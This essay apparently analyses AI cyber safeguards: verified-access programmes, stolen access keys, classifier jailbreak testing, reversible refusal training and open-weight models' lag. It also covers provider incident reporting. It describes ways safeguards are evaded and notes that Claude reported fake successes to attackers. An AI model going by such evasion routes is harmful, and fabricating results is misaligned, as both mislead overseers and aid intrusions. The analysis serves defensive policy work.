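Under verified access, a provider checks users' identity and purpose before any work begins, and opens sensitive abilities only to those who pass. Everyone else gets a model with stricter safeguards. A passport, a company registration or a record of past tests can settle some of the provider's doubts about a user by adding evidence that the conversation can't provide.

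### What a check adds

Suppose again that 10,000 users claim to be authorised testers and 100 of them are lying. The provider checks them all and admits 90% of the honest testers and 5% of the liars.

| | Attackers | Honest testers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% |
| Turned away | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |

Under the earlier rule, the provider refuses a group when more than about 2% of its members are attackers if the harm is 50 times the benefit, or more than about 0.1% if the harm is 1,000 times the benefit. The share of attackers is below both thresholds in the admitted group and above both in the group turned away. The check therefore lets the provider be more generous to some users and stricter with others, but it also turns away 990 honest testers.

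However, checking a user doesn't establish permission for each job. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but this confirmation is only the team's own statement. A verified tester could still attack a stranger's systems. But the provider would know the tester's name, and Anthropic normally keeps data on what members do, which should deter many people.

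### The two programmes

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme that the company now calls Daybreak. Anthropic's programme at first offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three levels, which also cover the stronger Mythos models.

| Level | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
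| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for security work, penetration tests |

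Anthropic checks individuals using a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations using their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. OpenAI also checks individuals using a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

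Anthropic forbids some uses at every level of its programme, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids members from testing systems without the owner's explicit permission and from sharing or reselling their access. Both companies' safeguards can still block approved users.

Anthropic may also turn down genuine security firms. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several possible reasons, including the risk that someone could force a firm to give up its access. It also describes a more cautious approach to firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. GTG-1002's operators only pretended to work for security firms, but a state could set up a real one with real certificates. These criteria address that problem, which identity checks can't.

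The access levels differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

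Blue removes the separate request screening, but the model keeps its refusal training, which evidently accounts for nearly all the refusals in this test. Blue may still help a lot with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for. Access to help with advanced work depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI approves a customer for Red, so a mistake in that decision could have serious consequences. The test measures willingness rather than skill. In another OpenAI test, of finding and writing up flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model.

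### Releasing the strongest models in stages

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

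By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations. Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it.

OpenAI took a broader approach that spring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that it was adding levels to its programme so that users who passed stronger verification would get access to stronger abilities. A small group is easier to check and has fewer accounts to steal, but it leaves out most of the organisations that attackers target.

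Even when a provider limits a model to a few approved users, it is hard to keep others out. Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release, helped by a member of their group who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. The provider and the organisations it approves all have employees and suppliers, so the provider ends up trusting many more people than it has checked.

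On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, but users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

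When the classifiers blocked requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them widely.

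### Why no reported attack used Fable or Mythos

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in its cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Effective safeguards could explain this, but there are other possible explanations.

Attackers had little time to use Fable 5. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). They returned on 1 July. Fable 5 was therefore available for about nine weeks, or roughly a quarter of the period.

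To see how much the absence of cases shows, suppose there were ten independent operations, spread evenly over the nine months. Let s be the chance that an attacker would use Fable 5 if it were available. The probability that none of the ten used it is then

(1 − 0.25s)¹⁰

The chance of seeing no cases is about 6% if every attacker would have used Fable 5, 26% if half would have, and 78% if only one in ten would have. The absence of cases is therefore evidence against attackers all switching to the best model at once, but it is consistent with a slower change. Long operations would have overlapped more with Fable 5's nine weeks, which makes the absence somewhat stronger evidence, but Anthropic may not have finished investigating the most recent operations.

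Price may also have put attackers off, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. But price is a poor explanation for attackers who used stolen keys, because someone else was paying.

Finally, some misuse may have gone undetected, since someone able to get past Fable 5's classifiers might also be good at avoiding notice. A large undetected campaign seems less likely, because the company keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days and can search it for attacks spread across many requests. The absence of Mythos is least surprising, since so few organisations had it.

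Anthropic could help explain the absence of cases by publishing how many of the attackers it banned had tried Fable 5. If many tried it, ran into the classifiers and went back to an older model, the safeguards are probably the reason. If hardly any tried it, price, habit or the short time available would be better explanations. For now, the direct tests of the classifiers are stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the absence of cases is.

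### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

Verified access works only if the person using an account is the one the provider checked. A customer's software usually identifies itself with an access key, a secret string sent with every request, and anyone with a copy looks like the customer to the provider.

Anthropic's September report describes fraudulent resellers who use stolen keys to sell cheap access to AI models, replacing each key when it stops working. One group, GTG-50021, also secretly gave its buyers a different model instead of Claude, stole their Anthropic login details and sold those to other resellers.

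An attacker can resell a stolen key or use it to run agents at the customer's expense, and the customer appears responsible. GTG-50029, the political activist, worked for a month using only stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The thieves took these keys from customers without breaking into Anthropic's systems. They apparently gained access only to the weaker models, since Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Mythos. A verified tester's account would be worth much more.

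In the example above, the check admitted only five attackers. If 50 of the 95 it rejected obtained verified users' keys, attackers would make up about 0.6% of the people using the admitted accounts, about ten times the earlier share. That is well above the 0.1% threshold for the most harmful abilities, even though the check would be working as designed.

Key theft also undermines account-level monitoring, because the owner's legitimate history makes the account look safe. Banning the account punishes the victim, so the remedies try to make a stolen key less useful and limit how long it works.

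The most direct remedy is to protect the keys. Members of Anthropic's programme who use keys must replace them at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average and a week at most. That is much better than three weeks, but an agent sending one request a second could still make about 300,000 requests in three and a half days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends a system in which a customer's software proves its identity and receives a temporary credential.

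OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret nobody can copy. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, it tells customers to check that their network address is on an approved list, so a digital access key copied to another network shouldn't work. These measures help less if the attacker controls a computer inside the customer's network.

Spending limits cap how much work a thief can do. A company that normally spends $100 a day and sets its limit at $150 leaves a thief $50 a day. With the same 50% margin, a company that spends $10,000 a day leaves $5,000. Limits therefore work best for small customers, who are also the least able to afford the bill.

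Anomaly alerts warn the provider or the owner when an account's activity suddenly changes. If someone uses a law firm's key to examine strangers' networks, the change is obvious. A penetration testing firm does that every day, so the content of requests is least useful for detecting misuse of the accounts with the strongest abilities. For those accounts, alerts have to rely more on where requests come from, when they arrive and whose systems they concern. GTG-50029 made its activity harder to spot by mixing it with the activity of the keys' owners.

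After an alert, a provider can cancel a key almost at once, but this may also stop the owner's legitimate software. A hospital that uses one key for everything will be reluctant to lose it. The decision is easier if the owner uses a different key for each job. A provider could also suspend only the sensitive abilities while it contacts the owner, which would limit the damage if the alert were false.

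Providers can also give users the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Someone who stole access to this tool couldn't use it to send agents into a bank's network. The list would still be dual use, because it shows an attacker where the code is weak.

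### Small defenders and independent researchers

The leading models still frequently refuse requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Verified access is meant to fix this, but large organisations find it easier to qualify.

Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The firm must also attest that it does background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

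OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which made almost no difference to the advanced requests in the company's test and leaves standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI doesn't let its support staff override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a fault in its verification process, the company removed access from some individual members, apologised and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Losing access in the middle of an investigation could be a serious problem for a researcher.

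Requiring a physical security key is reasonable, because an attacker could gain access through a verified user's poorly protected account, and a key reduces that risk at modest cost. A minimum company age is harder to justify. It may stop a criminal in a hurry, but a state can register a firm and wait a year, and the rule costs honest new firms a year of work.

Small organisations can get some of the benefit through other organisations. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to use its models on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work. It also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. These measures help people who need security work done, but they do less for independent researchers who want to do it themselves.

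### The older models

Verifying users lets a provider control only the abilities that it withholds from everyone else. By June 2026, Anthropic was sending riskier dual-use work through its verification programme, as Guru and colleagues describe, but Opus 4.6 still had no cyber safeguards that blocked requests. An attacker who can do the job with such a model has no reason to steal a verified tester's identity.

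Axios reported that Opus 4.8, which substitutes for Fable 5 on high-risk requests, lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. That may be true of the hardest requests, but attackers have used Opus models in real intrusions, so a weaker model can still do harm.

Applying safeguards to the newest models first makes sense because those models could add the most to what attackers can already do. Extending every safeguard to older models would use computing power and interrupt customers whose software depends on those models, and withdrawing the models would disrupt these customers even more. Providers could instead block only the clearest misuse, such as building ransomware, on every model they still offer. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its service for developers in February 2027, but access to that model was already limited to approved customers.

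## What do safeguards achieve when attackers can switch to other models?

A provider's refusals, monitoring and identity checks apply only to its own service. A banned attacker can open an account with another provider, or run an open-weight model where no provider can monitor or ban anyone. CyberCartel divided its work among three companies' models, and the operator in Taiwan moved to local models when the commercial ones refused to break in. If switching is this easy, safeguards on hosted models might do little except inconvenience honest customers.

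Uren (2026) made this case in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, during the debate over who should have Anthropic's Mythos models. He agreed with a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which he took to mean that nobody can now keep malicious people from getting powerful hacking abilities.

Attackers seem to be using the alternatives. Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency thinks attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine ready-made scaffolds with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This doesn't show how many attackers switched because a provider stopped them.

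### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers measure the lag by giving open-weight models the same tests as closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They then find the earliest closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two releases. Lee and Barry (2026) did this in October for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

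In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had similarly put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On long simulated intrusions, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Long intrusions are closer to what an orchestrating model has to do, so the higher figure may be the better guide, although AISI considers it weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

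The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has also caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new test networks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so restricting Mythos 5 kept that level of ability from the public for about five months. Uren's argument was premature in June but looks much stronger now, at least for models of that generation.

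### A test network with no planted way in

The best closed models have improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network where models can attempt intrusions without harming anyone. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the agents had to gain administrative control of the research section.

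*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models on a cyber range built by AISI. AISI's earlier ranges had weaknesses planted for the models to find, but this one had no planted weaknesses. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

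| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents received only an objective. They ran experiments and built some of their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer.

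GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least about 78%, though not necessarily 100%. If the rate were lower, the chance of 12 straight successes would be below 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Real networks differ from this one, though. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was also off, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment. The lack of neglected equipment could have made the attack harder rather than easier, because such equipment often gives an intruder an easier way in. AISI also thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering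 the agent could have improved the results.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in March or April 2027. Any attacker with enough computing power could then run such a model without safeguards, which was the test's most artificial condition.

The lag could also turn out longer or shorter than estimated. In July, AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one open model now has.

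### Buying time

The main reply to the objection is that safeguards delay attackers. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the strongest closed models can act before attackers have comparable help. Without safeguards, attackers could use a new closed model on the day it came out. Safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if an unprotected equivalent is certain to appear.

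Some defenders have used the time to search their own software for flaws. Project Glasswing's partners did this, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which government teams used frontier AI to search their own public code.

A second reply is that safeguards raise attackers' costs, but this isn't true of the price of tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

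c / p

GLM-5.2 would therefore be a cheaper choice than Opus 4.6 if it succeeded more than 54% as often. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the threshold would be only 1.4%.

Attackers who switch to a weaker model lose time and fail more often, as the operator in Taiwan found. Failed attempts also give victims more chances to notice them. Alexander Martin reports that the NCSC finds current scaffolds noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warns that this may change if the scaffolds' makers start to prioritise stealth.

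A third benefit is evidence, which providers can collect only while the attacker still uses a hosted model for part of the work. After that, investigators have only what they can find on the victims' networks and the attacker's own machines. Strict safeguards can therefore deprive investigators of evidence by driving attackers away. When a suspicious user makes a low-risk request, a provider may sometimes learn more by watching than by refusing, but this is a poor reason to help with an intrusion.

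### Known weaknesses and slow repairs

Delaying attackers helps least against the attacks happening now. The NCSC told Alexander Martin that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. An attacker who needs only an old flaw or a stolen password can manage with an older model.

GLM-5.2, whose weights have been public since June 2026, matches a Claude model released two months after GTG-1002's September 2025 campaign on long simulated intrusions. Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra from criminals therefore probably does little to prevent a repeat of that campaign. It does more for organisations whose networks are secure enough to withstand the older models, as Zero Energy withstood GPT-5.6 Sol.

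Even these organisations benefit only if they use the time to repair their systems. As a simple model, assume that half of the organisations that still have a certain flaw repair it every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still exposed is

2^(−L/h)

With a delay of six and a half months, about 1% of organisations are still exposed when the open model arrives if h is one month, but 47% are if h is six months. Another month of delay would halve the exposure in the first case and cut it by about a tenth in the second. Longer delays therefore reduce exposure proportionally much more for quick organisations than for slow ones.

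The model is also too optimistic, because it assumes that a fix already exists. Publishing a fix can itself help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM 5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

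This was a controlled test, and the attacks would have failed on updated machines. But it shows a problem with the argument that safeguards give defenders time to prepare. The more flaws defenders fix in that time, the more fixes attackers can study with open-weight models that are already available.

Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Each customer still has to install these updates, and a hospital may need to check first that they won't break its equipment.

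Defenders can't automate as freely as attackers, as Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, points out in Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company may have to stop work if its own agent crashes one of its servers. The months before an open model catches up therefore help defenders less than they would if both sides could move equally fast.

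### What developers can do before they publish weights

A developer can best prevent misuse before it publishes a model's weights. It can start by testing how well the model carries out intrusions on a simulated network. The test should measure what the model can do without its refusals, because attackers may use it that way.

The developer can also filter out training data that mainly teaches people to attack computers. Filtering keeps that knowledge out of the model, while refusal training leaves it there and trains the model not to share it. Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for a subject such as nerve agents, because so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. GLM 5.3 worked out its attacks on Firefox from the repairs, and a developer would struggle to filter out that skill without making the model worse at fixing software. An agent with web access can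 also look up facts that were left out of its training data.

Built-in refusals seem to offer little lasting protection. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. It gives no typical time for this, but the time hardly matters for some models, which had few safeguards to remove. AISI met hardly any resistance from safeguards in its own tests of recent open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation.

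Delaying the release of the weights is more dependable. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Whatever Moonshot's reasons for the delay, a developer can use the time between the two releases to see how people misuse the hosted version and to warn software makers about flaws the model finds. The developer can also decide not to publish the weights.

How much a developer achieves by delaying a release depends on what others have published. On 3 December, Raschka put another open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, compared with 93 for Kimi. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the best public alternative would have been at least as good as Ergo, so the lag behind closed models would have grown by at most 84 days. These figures measure general ability, and the added delay in cybersecurity could be different. One developer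 can still give the public some extra weeks by withholding its weights, but a longer delay would require several companies, in more than one country, to do the same.

AISI doesn't think that any current approach guarantees safety, but expects that several together could reduce the risk meaningfully.

### The case for publishing them

Open weights also help defenders, who can use a model without sending patient records or lists of unrepaired flaws outside their own machines. AISI adds that users can adapt an open-weight model to a particular task and rely on it to stay the same, since no provider can change or withdraw it. An independent researcher who fails a provider's identity check, or loses access through a fault in the process, can keep working with an open-weight model. Some safety research, including AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

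These benefits matter more as providers restrict their strongest models. If only approved organisations can use such a model, a small company without approval has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its software. With an open-weight model of similar ability, the company can look for them itself, although it needs someone who can fix them.

Advocates of open models have had to reconsider some of this. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious flaws came to light in October, which he described as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess was that more people and money were now going into repairs, and he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That is a fair reading, but responders would be just as busy if they were losing.

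The case for publishing a model is strongest when it is no better at intrusions than those already public. Such a model gives attackers little that they don't already have, and defenders still gain from having another model to choose from. The case is weaker for a model that would be the first open one able to break into a network like Zero Energy, because its developer can't withdraw it if defenders turn out to need another six months to prepare.

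## What do providers report after an incident?

A provider that finds a campaign on its service has information that victims, police, other AI companies and the public could use. Anthropic lists six steps for its threat intelligence team: detecting misuse, investigating it, attributing it where the evidence allows, banning the accounts, strengthening the safeguards and sharing what it has learned. In practice, these steps overlap. Anthropic was already banning accounts and warning organisations during the ten days it spent working out how far the GTG-1002 campaign reached.

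### From detection to a warning

Providers learn of some cases from outside tips. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic credits researchers at All Eyes on Wagner with the lead that exposed a Russian influence operation on its service. Anthropic says it explains how it found the activity in each influence case. It doesn't say the same about the intrusions, so readers can't tell how many of those its own monitoring caught.

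Investigators then read the records of what the agents did. These records are detailed but not fully reliable, because they include the model's own reports, which can be false. Claude's reports to GTG-1002 included successes that hadn't happened. The victim can often check such a claim by looking for a login it doesn't recognize, so warning the victim can also help the investigation.

Attribution is sometimes easy. Researchers at OALABS obtained more than 1,000 sessions in which a low-skilled attacker, who had broken into at least 14 companies, used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he had also asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name and had later confirmed his home network address to the agent. State groups rarely reveal this much about themselves, but a provider can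 warn victims before it has identified the attackers, and a victim such as a hospital can shut out an intruder without knowing who employs him.

A ban stops the attacker from using the model, but the attacker may still be inside the victims' networks. GTG-1002 apparently passed lasting access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude to use it. Victims may therefore need a warning even when the provider has found and closed all of the attacker's accounts.

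A provider may need time to work out whom to warn because a victim may appear in its records only as a set of network addresses. The owners of stolen access keys are easier to reach because they are already customers.

In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate". It didn't say how many it notified or when a warning would be inappropriate. Among the intrusions in its September 2026 report, it mentions contact with victims only for those by the ShinyHunters affiliates, though it may have contacted others.

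### Who needs what, and how soon

No single document suits everyone who could use the information. The timings below are rough judgements based on how fast these attacks move.

| Recipient | What would help most | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation with an intruder inside | Which accounts and systems the attacker reached | Hours |
| A customer whose access key an attacker is using | Which key to replace | Hours |
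| A target the attacker hasn't yet entered | The weakness the attacker was trying | A day or two |
| Other AI providers | Details that identify the attacker's accounts | Days |
| Police and security agencies | A list of victims and evidence of who is responsible | Days, or hours if essential services are at risk |
| Security companies | Technical traces they can add to their products | Days |
| Researchers and the public | How the campaign worked and how sure the provider is | Weeks or months |

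When an attack takes only hours, even a quick warning may come too late to save the data, but it can help the targeted company block the attacker's way in and prepare for an extortion demand. Spies often stay in a network much longer, so a warning after ten days could still prevent most of the loss.

Early warnings are more likely to be wrong. Let p be the probability that the attacker really got in, S the amount an organisation saves by finding out now, and C the cost of checking. On average, a warning is worth sending when

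p > C / S

If checking for an intrusion costs an organisation $5,000 and early discovery saves it $500,000, the provider should send a warning whenever the probability of an intrusion is above 1%. This calculation leaves out lost trust, since an organisation that has checked 99 false alarms may ignore the next warning. The provider can limit this problem by stating how sure it is and where to look, which also makes the check cheaper.

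A public accusation against a government needs much stronger evidence than a warning does. A provider can warn people early and wait to make any accusation until it is certain who was responsible.

### Anthropic's three reports

The three reports that Anthropic published in August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026 differ in almost everything a reader would want to compare.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
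|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before publication | Two to three months for the extortion campaign | About two months | Up to about nine months |
| Detail | Several kinds of misuse, with simulated ransom notes | One campaign, stage by stage, in 13 pages | Six cyber groups, alongside six other areas of misuse |
| Who was responsible | One unnamed criminal | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" | Worded differently for each group |
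| Indicators of compromise | Shared with authorities | None in the report | Listed for five of the six cyber groups |

The first delay runs from June, when Anthropic identified the extortion campaign according to its November report, to August 27, when it published the August report. The longest delays are in the September 2026 report, because it collects operations that the company disrupted over nine months. For example, the activist behind GTG-50029 was at work in the spring.

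Anthropic became more careful about attribution. In September 2026 it called its view of GTG-20006 "consistent with public reporting" about a known Russian group, which at least points readers to evidence from someone else. It wrote that the operators of GTG-10007 "likely" lived in Changsha, China, and explained that one of the students had been applying for a job in offensive cyber operations at a Chinese security company. It called the extortionists "suspected" affiliates of ShinyHunters. This is more informative than one strong statement with few reasons. The reports still don't give probabilities for these terms, so it's hard to know how much surer "high confidence" is than "likely".

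Anthropic also handled the correction to GTG-1002's reported request speed fairly well. A dated note at the foot of the page gives the old and new wording, so anyone who had seen the first figure repeated elsewhere could learn it was wrong.

### The missing indicators

An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a technical trace, such as a network address, that victims can use to recognise an attack. The November report contained none, which was one of defenders' main complaints about it. The Stack quoted a security consultant, Kostas T, who said the company hadn't given defenders "a single IOC" and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

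Kevin Beaumont had argued that existing defences could probably detect the group's tools. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, he suggested that Anthropic had left out the indicators because they would have proved him right. That is only a guess about motive, but Anthropic could easily have answered it by publishing them.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to share them with the general public. This arrangement can protect many people, since a large security company can add the indicators to products that thousands of businesses use. It doesn't help organisations that use none of those products, and it doesn't let independent researchers check Anthropic's account.

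Public indicators would have been unusually useful in that case because the report came out fairly soon. On 13 November 2025, a company that keeps 90 days of network traffic records could have searched back to 15 August, before the first activity that Anthropic confirmed. When the September 2026 report came out, the same company could have searched back only to June, and some of the operations in that report had ended months earlier.

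The September report lists indicators for every cyber group it profiles except GTG-10007. These indicators include network addresses, web domains and places where attackers sent stolen data. Such lists go out of date quickly when attackers can easily change their tools. GTG-20006's agents, for example, rebuilt its software whenever a security product recognised it. The lists are still useful for finding past intrusions if the victim has kept its records.

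Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency, had asked how the chains of agents worked, where the model had made things up and how often people had to step in. She gave prompts and code samples as examples of what would help. Such details would help defenders more than indicators do with the next campaign, because indicators help them find one that has already happened. The September report meets part of her request by describing several groups' workflows and listing "skills", reusable instructions that attackers had written for their agents. It doesn't give the agents' error rates, so readers still can't judge how reliable the agents were.

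### An entry in MITRE's catalogue

GTG-1002's campaign also has an entry (C0062) in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Guru and colleagues used in their study of banned accounts. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques and briefly describes how the group used each. A company can compare the list with the kinds of attack its own systems can detect.

The entry also gives the campaign a fixed name, which is useful. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to a group it had "previously reported" as GTG-10002. This is probably GTG-1002 with an extra zero, but a reader or program searching for the original name would miss the reference.

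MITRE's entry does not independently confirm what Anthropic reported, because all 26 of its technique descriptions cite the same source, apparently Anthropic's full report. Guru and colleagues, who could consult the company's own records, counted 30 techniques. The difference may come partly from how each counted, and perhaps also because MITRE could catalogue only what Anthropic had chosen to publish.

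MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, calling the group a "likely China nexus espionage actor". Its summary is less careful about scale, describing the group using Claude for everything from reconnaissance to data theft "at approximately 30 entities". Readers could mistake these targets for victims, as some journalists did.

### What other companies publish

Google Threat Intelligence Group released an edition of its AI Threat Tracker on 16 November 2026, the fifth in 376 days, or about one every three months on average. Some attacks may still take longer than that to be reported. The February 2026 edition covered the last quarter of 2025, so it could have reported an attack from early October more than four months after it happened, and one from late December after about six weeks.

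Google also has an unusual range of evidence. For its May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group used misuse of Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. It can sometimes see both what an attacker asked a model to do and what happened to the target. In its summary of one edition, Google reported the first case it had found of an attacker who had a working attack, probably developed with AI's help, on a previously unknown flaw. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

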